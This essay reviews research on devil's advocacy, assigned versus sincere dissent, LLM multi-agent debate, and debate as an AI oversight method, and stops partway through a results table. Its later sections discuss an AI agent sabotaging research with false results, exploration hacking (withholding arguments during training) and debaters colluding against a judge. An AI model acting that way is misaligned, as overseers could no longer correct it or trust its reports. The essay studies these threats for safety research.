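Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups work on a strategic business problem using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Groups using either form of structured conflict made better recommendations and identified better assumptions than the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

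Studies have not ranked the two methods consistently. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. The groups that used devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the "expert" approach. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes this approach as basing a decision on the analyses and proposals of staff experts. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarize past research as favouring both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry over the expert approach. But the expert approach is an undemanding comparison, because a devil's advocate's critique gives people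 more material to think about as well as more conflict. Similarly, a discussion among language models produces more answers than a single model does.

None of these comparisons includes a sincere dissenter. Nemeth and her colleagues included one in two experiments that held the arguments constant. In the first, which Nemeth describes in Spirituality & Health, four people sat at a table separated by partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All four favoured a low sum. Each participant read messages that the experimenters had written in advance. In these messages, two of the others agreed with her, and the third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high sum, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

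Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced a sincere dissenter listed more thoughts that weren't paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides about equally. Those who faced a devil's advocate had read the same arguments but mostly thought of further reasons for the position they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether it helps if a devil's advocate believes the assigned position. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice typing dissenting comments from a script. In one condition, the accomplice was presented as a sincere dissenter. In the other three, she was presented as a devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know her real opinion, knew she disagreed with what she argued, or knew she agreed with it. Afterwards, participants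 proposed as many solutions as they could.

Only sincere dissent increased the number and quality of the solutions. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ detectably, and even the advocate who believed her arguments did worse than the sincere dissenter using the same script. In people, then, assigning the dissent seems to be partly what makes it less effective. Nemeth suggests that a role-player shows no courage, and that others engage with her differently because they know they can't change her mind.

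Incentives may also matter. Business Standard's *Book Extract* notes that an assigned advocate who lets the majority refute her arguments has still done her job, whereas a genuine dissenter wants to win people over. This weakness arises only when dissent is an assigned role, and a designer could remove it by rewarding a debate opponent for persuading a judge, or by rewarding a red team for each confirmed fault.

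Neither of Nemeth's experiments measured whether a group got the right answer. There is no correct sum for pain and suffering, and listing more good ideas doesn't show that a group would reach a more accurate verdict. Roberto (2012) describes giving groups a task that did have a right answer, a murder mystery devised by the psychologist Garold Stasser in which members have to bring scattered clues together. In some groups, one member acted as devil's advocate, with instructions to question assumptions and probe the others' reasoning. Those groups did much better than groups without an advocate.

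The results are compatible because Roberto and his co-authors compared an advocate with no advocate, while Nemeth and her colleagues compared an advocate with a sincere dissenter. Assigned dissent could be better than none and still worse than sincere dissent. An advocate can also help solve the mystery without making any false objections, by asking questions that draw out information the others hold.

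### Agreeable and contrary personas

Binwei Yao and colleagues tried to control how readily language models disagree. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* they study what they call disagreement collapse, which occurs when agents start out divided, at least one of them has the right answer, and they fail to end in unanimous agreement on it. The disagreement collapse rate is

(cases that end unanimously wrong + cases that end still divided) / (cases that start divided with at least one agent right).

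Despite its name, the rate rises both when agents keep their different answers and when the correct agent gives in. Suppose ten discussions start with one agent right and one wrong. If four end with both right, three with both wrong and three still divided, the rate is 60%, though only three collapsed in the ordinary sense. Two agents that never changed their answers would score 100%.

Yao and colleagues measured the rate in discussions among Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B agents on academic and common-sense questions. It was 55% to 86% with two agents and 27% to 52% with three. A third agent can break a tie, so some of that drop may be unrelated to sycophancy.

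GPT-5-mini also rated how far each agent merely echoed the others. Across the common-sense settings, agents with higher ratings gave up right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. But part of this correlation comes from how the ratings were made, because GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their responses to match others.

To test the effect of personality, the researchers wrote eight sets of instructions. Under the most agreeable, the "peacemaker", an agent's primary goal was to please the other agents, even at the expense of accuracy. Under the least agreeable, the "troublemaker", an agent was to put accuracy and honesty first, even if that meant disagreeing. The troublemaker is permitted to disagree but not ordered to, so it is closer to an honest reviewer than to a devil's advocate.

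The researchers then tried every combination of personas. The table shows the results for pairs of agents on the common-sense questions.

| Pair | No persona | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen agents | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% |

The Qwen pair did worst when both agents were peacemakers. Yao and colleagues conclude that the best groups mix peacemakers with troublemakers, which preserves some disagreement while still letting the agents reach an answer. That was true of a group of three, but the mixed-model pair in the table did best with two troublemakers.

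Choosing the best combination gained only 0.3 points for the Qwen pair and 1.1 for the mixed pair. The sampling error on each score is about one point, and the best of 45 or 81 combinations will score well partly by luck. A single Qwen agent scored 85.5%, higher than any pair. Personas mattered more on the academic questions, where the best and worst combinations differed by up to 5.9 points. There is therefore better evidence that flattery does harm than that contrariness helps.

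Changing the persona of a judge that chose between the agents' answers made little difference, possibly because an instruction to please everyone doesn't help a judge choose when the agents disagree.

### Hostile replies and unchanged answers

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, measured separately whether agents express disagreement and whether they change their positions. Committees of two or three agents discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Some committees used copies of one model, some used three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and some mixed models from different developers. At each turn, the replying agent received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to stress-test every position, or no instruction about tone.

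Hostile instructions changed what the models wrote. Members told to be friendly reported strong agreement with the message they were answering in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, depending on the committee, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% for members told to be hostile. With no tone instruction the range was 64.7% to 92.4%, so the models were already inclined to agree. An outside model that read the replies without knowing the instructions mostly confirmed the levels of agreement the members had reported.

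In two-member committees built from a single model, 71% of the hostile replies still leaned toward agreement. Across all committees, members strongly disagreed in only 9 of 7,797 replies. In one exchange, both members rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. The hostile member strongly agreed with that conclusion but attacked two of the other member's reasons, including the idea that university is a fundamental right.

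The members' final choice matched their initial one in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. These were opinion questions with no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether members were right to keep their answers.

This stability contrasts with the widespread conformity that other researchers have reported, partly because the studies counted different cases. Hao and colleagues studied only questions where the agents had disagreed, whereas many of Qian's members agreed from the start and had nothing to concede. Qian's turn-by-turn results for two-member committees support this explanation. After a peer strongly agreed with them, members changed their conclusion less than 1% of the time. After a peer leaned toward disagreement, they changed it 22% of the time in single-model committees, 18% in same-family committees and 11% in mixed ones.

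Another possible cause is that models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen option an average probability of 46% when it had seen only the question, and 93% once its own answer was part of the discussion. The members also reasoned before replying and faced one argument at a time, rather than a list of several peers who all disagreed with them.

Qian tested assigned dissent in the mixed committees. At chosen points, one member received an order, unknown to the other, to oppose the main conclusion of the message it was answering. All the challengers disagreed as ordered, and the share of their partners' replies that leaned toward disagreement rose from 26% to 76%. But the partners changed their answers in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in discussions without the order, a difference of about four cases in 300.

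Ordering models to disagree can add conflict to a transcript while leaving the verdicts almost unchanged, but the forced arguments had a subtler effect on one model, Qwen. Its rating of its own earlier statement fell from 6.8 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale after forced opposition, more than twice the drop after a natural reply. The rating barely changed for Inkling, the only other model Qian could measure this way.

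### How a compulsory objection changes both error rates

Neither set of experiments measured how often an agent told to disagree invents a fault. Suppose a function calculates the average of a student's exam marks, and its specification guarantees at least one mark. A reviewer told to object finds nothing wrong, so it reports that the function crashes when the list is empty. That is true, but the specification rules out an empty list. If the coordinator upholds the objection, the system rejects correct code.

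The effect on both error rates depends on how well the coordinator checks objections. Consider an invented example with the same 700 sound and 300 faulty pieces of work as before. Left to its own judgement, the reviewer objects to 70 sound pieces and 240 faulty ones, and names a real fault in each of the 240. When ordered to object, it objects to all 1,000. Looking harder helps it find real faults in 20 more faulty pieces, but it invents faults in the remaining 40 faulty pieces and in all 700 sound ones.

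| Reviewer | Objections the coordinator upholds | Sound work rejected | Faulty work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its own judgement | All real, 30% of false | 21 (3%) | 60 (20%) |
| Ordered to object | All real, 30% of false | 210 (30%) | 28 (9.3%) |
| Ordered to object | All real, no false | 0 (0%) | 40 (13.3%) |
| Ordered to object | 75% of real, 10% of false | 70 (10%) | 101 (33.7%) |

With the same coordinator, the order roughly halves the amount of faulty work that gets through but multiplies rejections of sound work by ten. It also stops 12 of the faulty pieces for a fault they don't have. The author agent may then fix the wrong thing and resubmit the work with the real fault still in it.

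If the coordinator never upholds a false objection, the order to object does no harm and the system gains 20 extra discoveries. In the last row, the coordinator has begun to discount the reviewer's objections because the reviewer always objects. It dismisses most of the invented faults but also a quarter of the real ones, and the system does worse on both counts than it did when the reviewer was free to approve.

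Some evidence suggests that real models behave like the reviewer in this example. Song's reviewer mostly added false alarms when it went back to look for new errors, and GPT-4o rejected far more correct functions when Jin and Chen also asked it for a fix. A designer can reduce the pressure to find faults by letting an assigned critic report that it looked and found none.

### Can an insincere objection still help?

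Defenders of assigned dissent may reply that an objection can be useful without being right, or even sincere, if it makes others check. Nemeth agrees that it need not be right, but she objects to the pretence. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she says that one person who breaks a majority's unanimity frees others to think for themselves, even if that person is wrong. The murder mystery result also supports the defenders' reply somewhat, since groups with a devil's advocate solved it more often even though the advocate was playing a role.

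It is unclear whether pretence matters to a language model. In Nemeth's experiments, participants knew that the devil's advocate was playing a part. But an operator can choose not to tell the other agents that an objection was assigned, and they can then respond only to its words, not to the sincerity behind it. The other agents in Qian's discussions weren't told about the assignment, and the challengers still changed few answers. But most of those discussions would otherwise have been friendly, so the challengers were often attacking a conclusion they shared and may have had no good argument against it.

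If the reply is right, a false objection should lead other reviewers to find real faults that it did not mention. To test this, an experimenter could have reviewers judge work already known to be sound or faulty, then judge it again, with access to the code and its tests both times. Before the second judgement, some reviewers would only be asked to look again. Others would receive a false objection to a sound part of the work, either unlabelled or with a note that its author was told to object. Insincere dissent would be worth using if reviewers who read the false objection ran more tests and caught more unrelated faults than those merely asked to look again, without rejecting more sound work. If they caught no more, the operator could get the same benefit from a plain request.

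A second comparison would show whether genuine dissent is better still. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey asked people for their preferences, used the answers to form three-person groups that either agreed or disagreed from the start, and assigned a devil's advocate in some groups. The same design would work with reviewers sorted by their independent first verdicts. All the groups should use the same amount of compute, because a devil's advocate has to do better than one more independent reviewer would with the same compute.

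Sorting reviewers by their first verdicts is also an easy way to find genuine dissent. If one of five reviewers rejects the work before seeing the others' opinions, the operator can pass its objection to the others instead of assigning a reviewer to object. This fails when all five share a blind spot, and ordering one of them to object won't give it the missing knowledge. For such cases, Qian suggests giving agents different information, environments or tools so that they have something to disagree about, but has not yet tested this.

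## Debate before a judge: why the truth is supposed to win

An agent ordered to disagree has no stake in whether its objection is right. Judged debate changes this by making two agents compete. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Each agent answers the question, and then the two take turns making short statements. A judge, who may know much less than either agent, reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so if the winner scores +1, the loser scores −1.

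In one example from Irving and colleagues, two agents debate where to go on vacation, one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents don't discuss the beaches or the weather, because each attacks what it considers the weakest point in the other's case. The researchers compare debate to the board game Go. The best move depends on a huge number of possible continuations, but one game between two strong players is evidence of which moves were best, and even a novice can count the score.

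The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, honest agents will win more often, and training will make both agents more honest. Developers could then use the agents' answers without holding a debate over each one.

### Why opposed rewards discourage giving in

Suppose an author agent's code contains a fault, and a reviewer has an 80% chance of convincing a judge of it. If both agents earn a reward when the task is finished, the reviewer may do best to keep quiet. In a debate where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, objecting earns the reviewer 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, while conceding earns it −1. The reviewer also has a reason to look for the most convincing objection it can find. An agent that is only told to disagree has no such reason, because any objection satisfies the instruction.

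But the same rewards can encourage false objections. If the code is sound and the reviewer's only role is to argue against it, a reviewer who invents a fault with a 10% chance of fooling the judge earns −0.8 on average, which is still better than conceding. Irving and colleagues therefore let the agents choose their own answers, including the same one. The judge then rewards the agent that made the more useful true statements. They also suggest that graded scores might give a losing agent less reason to gamble on a misleading argument.

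They considered rewarding both agents when both are honest, but this seemed to make the design worse because, without an independent definition of honesty, the agents could earn the reward by supporting each other's lies. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trains two agents with the shared goal of producing responses that are safe but don't refuse harmless requests. A shared goal avoids the incentive to invent faults, but it gives neither agent a reason to expose an error that the shared reward doesn't penalize. Even with opposed rewards, debaters might cooperate against the judge.

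These incentives come from training. If a model hasn't had that training, telling it that it will win points for persuading a judge is only another instruction, like the payoffs Wynn and colleagues described to their agents.

### Finding one wrong number among many

A false claim about a sum shows how a judge can settle a dispute without redoing the work. Suppose a claimant says that 3, 8, 5, 1, 9, 4, 7 and 2 add up to 40. The correct sum is 39, but the judge has time to look at only one of the numbers.

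The claimant must state a subtotal for each half of the list, and the two subtotals must add up to the claimed total. The opponent then picks a half whose subtotal is wrong. The claimant splits that half in the same way, and they continue until only one number is left.

| Step | Claimant's subtotals | True subtotals | Opponent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 + 23 = 40 | 17 and 22 | The last four numbers |
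| 2 | 13 + 10 = 23 | 13 and 9 | The last two numbers |
| 3 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 7 and 2 | The last number |

The judge looks at the last number, sees a 2 where the claimant said 3, and rules for the opponent. Choosing different subtotals would not have helped the claimant, because two correct subtotals add up to the correct total, so a false total always has at least one false subtotal. If the claimant had told the truth throughout, the judge would have found the stated number whichever halves the opponent picked.

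Each step halves the part in dispute, so 1,024 numbers need 10 steps and a million need 20. The judge checks one addition per step and looks at one number at the end. The opponent does much more work, because it must add up the numbers to know which half is wrong.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large number. The agents narrow their dispute to a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

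Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) show in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that a debate about code can narrow in a similar way. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author agent defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a shared library, and the author agent cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge now only needs to check which version is installed.

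### The PSPACE result

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to describe how powerful debate could be. A judge working alone can solve problems in the class P, which take polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If one agent proposes a solution and the judge only checks it, the judge can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check but may be hard to find.

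A debate adds an opponent who looks for the best reply. In a debate of two statements, the first agent wins if it can find a statement that no reply can turn the judge against. With more turns, it needs an opening statement that leaves it an answer to every possible reply, and each answer must hold up against every further reply in the same way.

Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play lets a polynomial-time judge decide any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. Examples include counting an exponentially large collection of objects that are each easy to check, and finding perfect play in a game with a limited number of turns. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has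 proved it.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never miss a winning argument, a judge who follows an exact procedure without error, and a question with a precise answer. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and do not expect practical AI systems to solve all of PSPACE. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) adds that Irving and colleagues mention the zero-sum game but do not formally analyse how the agents would play it.

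### What has to go right in practice

For the truth to win in a real debate, a false answer must contain a flaw that the debaters can isolate. A wrong sum always does, because if every part were correct, the total would be too. But many judgements require weighing several lines of evidence, and someone can weigh them badly without getting any single item wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest that one agent should summarize the evidence, with its confidence in each point, and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They are not sure this works when combining the evidence is more complicated than adding it up.

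Random processes cause a related problem. A dishonest agent could claim that a fair coin landed heads 20 times in a row. A judge who examines only one toss will find it plausible, but the chance of the whole sequence is less than one in a million. Irving and colleagues have no general protocol for disputes like this.

The opponent must also be able to find the flaw. If the claimant is much more capable, it may be able to tell lies that the opponent can't refute. Irving and colleagues therefore propose training one model to play both sides, so that the debaters have the same general ability. But copies of a model can share a blind spot, and some flaws are too hard for either side to find.

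The judge must then recognize the flaw. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a mathematical proof that runs to thousands of pages. The agents narrow it to a single question of logic, such as whether a function defined as the only one with a certain property is unique. The judge might be able to check the logic without knowing the mathematics, but people may be bad at this. People also tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better at persuasion and deception than they are, and whether truth has any advantage when claims are hard to check.

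Occasional random mistakes by the judge are less serious. A judge who gets 1% of simple operations wrong would make a mistake in about 10% of debates over 1,024 numbers, because each debate requires the judge to do only ten additions and check one number. The same judge would almost certainly make a mistake adding up all the numbers alone. But if the judge always makes the same kind of mistake, the debaters can learn to exploit it.

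Finally, training must teach both agents to play well. Self-play has produced very strong Go programs, which gives some hope, but Irving and colleagues describe how it could fail. Once both agents have learned to be honest, they get little practice at exposing lies and may forget how. An agent that starts lying again would then win for a while.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that earlier theory mostly analyses the game between two debaters for a known judge and ignores the learning process. It shows that adversarial debate is sometimes not the best way to learn from a judge. So even if honesty is provably the best strategy in a debate, training may not find it, and another training method may work better.

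### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested the game on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. At first, dishonest debaters used familiar tricks, such as evading questions and changing what an ambiguous statement meant. New rules dealt with many of these tricks. Under one rule, cross-examination, a debater can question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no record of what has been said since, so it can't adapt its answers to the current dispute.

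Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the error.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of smaller primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater that could always tell which one would be able to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Splitting each range again repeats the problem.

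Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that its own proof is much easier to check. They worry more about similar ordinary arguments. To defend a false answer, a dishonest debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true anyway. It argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim the same way. After many rounds, it has either reached a true claim or gathered enough false assumptions to make the answer look well supported.

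The judge can't easily tell this from an honest debate. In both cases one debater presents a long, complicated argument and the other insists that it contains an error but can't say where. If one of the argument's 1,000 steps is false, the judge must check 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. In the sum example, an opponent might learn from a reliable source that the total is wrong but be unable to add up either half. If the opponent picked a half at random each time and the claimant had misstated only one number, the opponent would expose the claimant in one debate out of 1,024.

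Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when a random search would probably find any flaw in the argument, either because the argument is short or because it could be wrong only if many of its steps were wrong. Limiting the honest debater's computing power reduces the problems that debate can settle from the complexity class PSPACE to the class MA. MA is similar to NP, except that the judge may use random sampling and accept a small risk of error.

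### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by making the claimant write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent can find any error by working through the steps itself. It then challenges one step, and the judge checks only that step. The method is doubly efficient because the honest debater and the judge each need only a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

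Human judges often disagree, so the protocol also allows claims about how likely people are to make a particular judgement. Suppose an agent is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn. It excludes one study and predicts that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in the study's method. If the opponent disputes this, a sample of raters judges the study. The agent wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

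This approach works only if the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and small errors in those predictions don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors express the second condition as a limit K. If the probability of each human judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K × δ. If K is large, many errors that are each too small for the judge to notice could lead a long argument to the wrong conclusion.

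For a fixed K, the theorem shows that the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument, but that number can still be very large. The protocol in the proof requires 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 ratings of a disputed step, or about 20 million when K is 1, and the theorem does not show that collecting so many is feasible.

Another limit is the need to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's own reasoning may be short while a version people can check is too long to produce. In the code review example, the author agent would have to document how and why every part of the program works before the reviewer raised its first objection.

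The opponent also has a mathematical purpose. Classical theorems show that a single powerful agent can prove very complex claims to a weak judge, but they don't apply when the work depends on human judgements that have no known formula. Competition between two agents avoids this limitation. However, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops efficient single-agent methods for computations of this kind, so an opponent may not always be necessary.

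### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol in the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues again splits claims into parts, but the opponent no longer has to find the false part. One agent, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one a human judge can check.

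Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, one of which is false, but neither agent can tell which. The estimator says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover must then find an error in these probabilities. If it picks a true subclaim, the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points, and the prover earns little. If the prover hides the error in the same way in the next round, the estimator will be off by at most one percentage point. Under the original rules, the opponent would have had to pick out the false subclaim, and would probably have lost.

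But the estimator can't safely assign low probabilities to everything. An honest prover can pick the subclaim that the estimator has underrated most and pursue it until the estimator contradicts itself or the judge checks the facts. The reward grows each round, so exposing the estimator late makes up for earlier losses.

This works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the question is whether a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all studies) would have to be wrong to remove that majority. The conclusion can be certain to change only if each favourable study has at least a 25%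 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all of its 100 steps to be true, one false step overturns it, and ρ is 100.

The sum example is not stable in this sense. Both subtotals have to be right at every step, so ρ is 2. Training needs on the order of ρ raised to the number of steps in debates before it gets a useful signal. For 1,024 numbers, halving takes 10 steps, so training needs about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, debates, which is no better than checking every number. The halving method is fast only when the opponent can work out which half is wrong.

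The protocol rejects a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors accept this because they can't distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones. They suggest that software could check mathematical proofs, which often depend on every step, while debate handles claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. For code, the prover could provide enough tests that no single test has to be conclusive.

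The guarantees apply only on average over many questions, not to each one. The proof shows that for any prover there is an estimator that can compete with it using only moderately more computation, but the procedure that constructs this estimator needs the right answers and can't be run in practice. The bound on the estimator's size also grows at least eightfold with each additional subclaim, so each claim can be split into only a few. The researchers found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version and corrected it by changing the definition of stability.

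*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens these guarantees for the same class of problems. In its version, the opponent either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim to pursue. Suppose the claimant says that 66 of 99 studies support its conclusion. If most don't, at least 17 of the 66 must be misreported, so checking one of the 66 at random exposes the lie about a quarter of the time. If the claimant says that only 50 support it, a single misreported study could reverse the result, and the opponent wins by pointing this out.

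If each study's reliability can be disputed in the same way, down to three levels, the opponent has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the lie in each debate. About 190 debates would raise that chance to 95%, whereas checking every branch would mean checking 99³ claims, or 970,299. Honesty is now the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Further progress would require assumptions about how people reach those verdicts.

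### What a safety case would need

Even if debate always led judges to the right verdict, this would not show that an AI system is safe to use. In a safety case, developers set out their reasons and evidence for believing that a system will not cause serious harm where they plan to use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company would use debate to train the agent to be honest.

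The company would first have to show that training had found the best strategies. An agent might avoid some successful arguments during training so that training would not reinforce them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. For instance, the agent could never use an argument that would reveal a way of sabotaging research. One possible test is to keep training the agent's opponent while leaving the agent unchanged. If the agent's rewards barely fall, it was probably not holding back. But Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking.

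The company would also need to show that the best debating strategy is to give correct answers, which depends on more than the judge's skill. An agent could use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who saw only the last subclaim would not notice. Some true answers, such as an experienced researcher's sense that an experiment is worth running, may have no step-by-step defence. And because human time is scarce, models would often stand in for human judges, so the company would need evidence that the models judge as people would.

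The agent must then stay honest in use, where it will meet situations that training did not cover. Buhl and colleagues propose holding debates about its actions and continuing to train it on the results. The agent would work in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and send back a research paper, and the company would then reset the data centre. The company would hold several debates about the paper and use it only if it passed all of them. As with multiple reviewers, the extra debates add little if they make the same errors.

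Finally, the remaining errors must be tolerable. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 0.5% will take five bad ones on average. This is acceptable only if serious harm would require many more than five bad actions, and if the errors don't cluster in a single run. The argument therefore doesn't cover settings where one bad action could cause a disaster.

Buhl and colleagues don't think developers could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also criticizes such work for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. In alignment research, safety cases often serve to justify a system after it has been built. Experiments on judges' accuracy address only a small part of what the case requires. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward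 Stronger Models* tests what it describes as a narrower prerequisite, whether debate helps a weaker judge tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers can be verified.

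## When debate makes a judge more accurate

The result of an experiment on judged debate depends heavily on what debate is compared with. Researchers can compare it with the same judge deciding alone, or with consultancy, in which one agent, the consultant, argues for an answer unopposed. If the judge is more accurate with debate than with consultancy, the reason may be that the debate informed the judge, or only that the consultant misled it.

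### Early experiments with a hidden text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue over hard questions about long passages and found that one or two turns of argument did not make the judges more accurate. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate made judges more accurate than consultancy did when the debaters had read a text that the judges had not. One of the researchers explains the design in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The texts were short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the debaters could show the judge verified quotations. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who guessed would score 50% under either method.

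Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated this in 2024 with language models as debaters. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. People who judged without seeing the story reached up to 88% accuracy, as cited in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) showed in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that training a model to win such debates also made the judge more accurate, although an earlier attempt at training had not.

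The gains shrank when Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters.

Debate helps a judge who must choose between two answers about a text they can't read, because the debaters supply evidence from it. Suppose the question is whether a character knew about a letter. One debater says she didn't and quotes a line in which she looks surprised. The other quotes a later line in which she admits to hiding it. A judge who heard only the first debater would never see the second quotation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage weakens once the judge can read the passage.

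A code reviewer can usually read the code but needs help noticing errors. The hidden-text results apply more directly to a judge that can't read all the material, such as a coordinator that sees specialists' reports on a very large program.

### A critic for work the judge can see

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested the harder case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. An author agent solved a problem, and a critic running on the same model said whether it agreed and why. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, there was no critic, and the author agent always defended its own answer. This is a fairer baseline than a consultancy in which the consultant must argue for a falsehood half the time.

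The problems were 976 programming contest questions and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

F1 = 2 × (times the judge gave the verdict rightly) / (times it gave the verdict + times it should have),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. This penalizes a judge that approves everything. If 608 of 1,000 answers are correct, such a judge is right 60.8% of the time. Its F1 is 0.756 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

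Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 above its level under consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. The gain was 14.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash, and 15.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5. For the larger Qwen pair, it was 14.0 points with the main prompt and 7.3 with a simpler one, so about half the gain depended on how the researchers instructed the judge. Macro-F1 did not change significantly in the other two pairings.

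In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input on which the program failed. On the programming questions, adding a second consultant to argue for the answer did not help judges as much as a critic did.

In June 2026 the researchers rewrote their online account and added three sets of competition mathematics problems. The table uses scores from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal). Each pair lists the debater first, then the judge.

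| Task and pair | Answer alone | With author's defence (consultancy) | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
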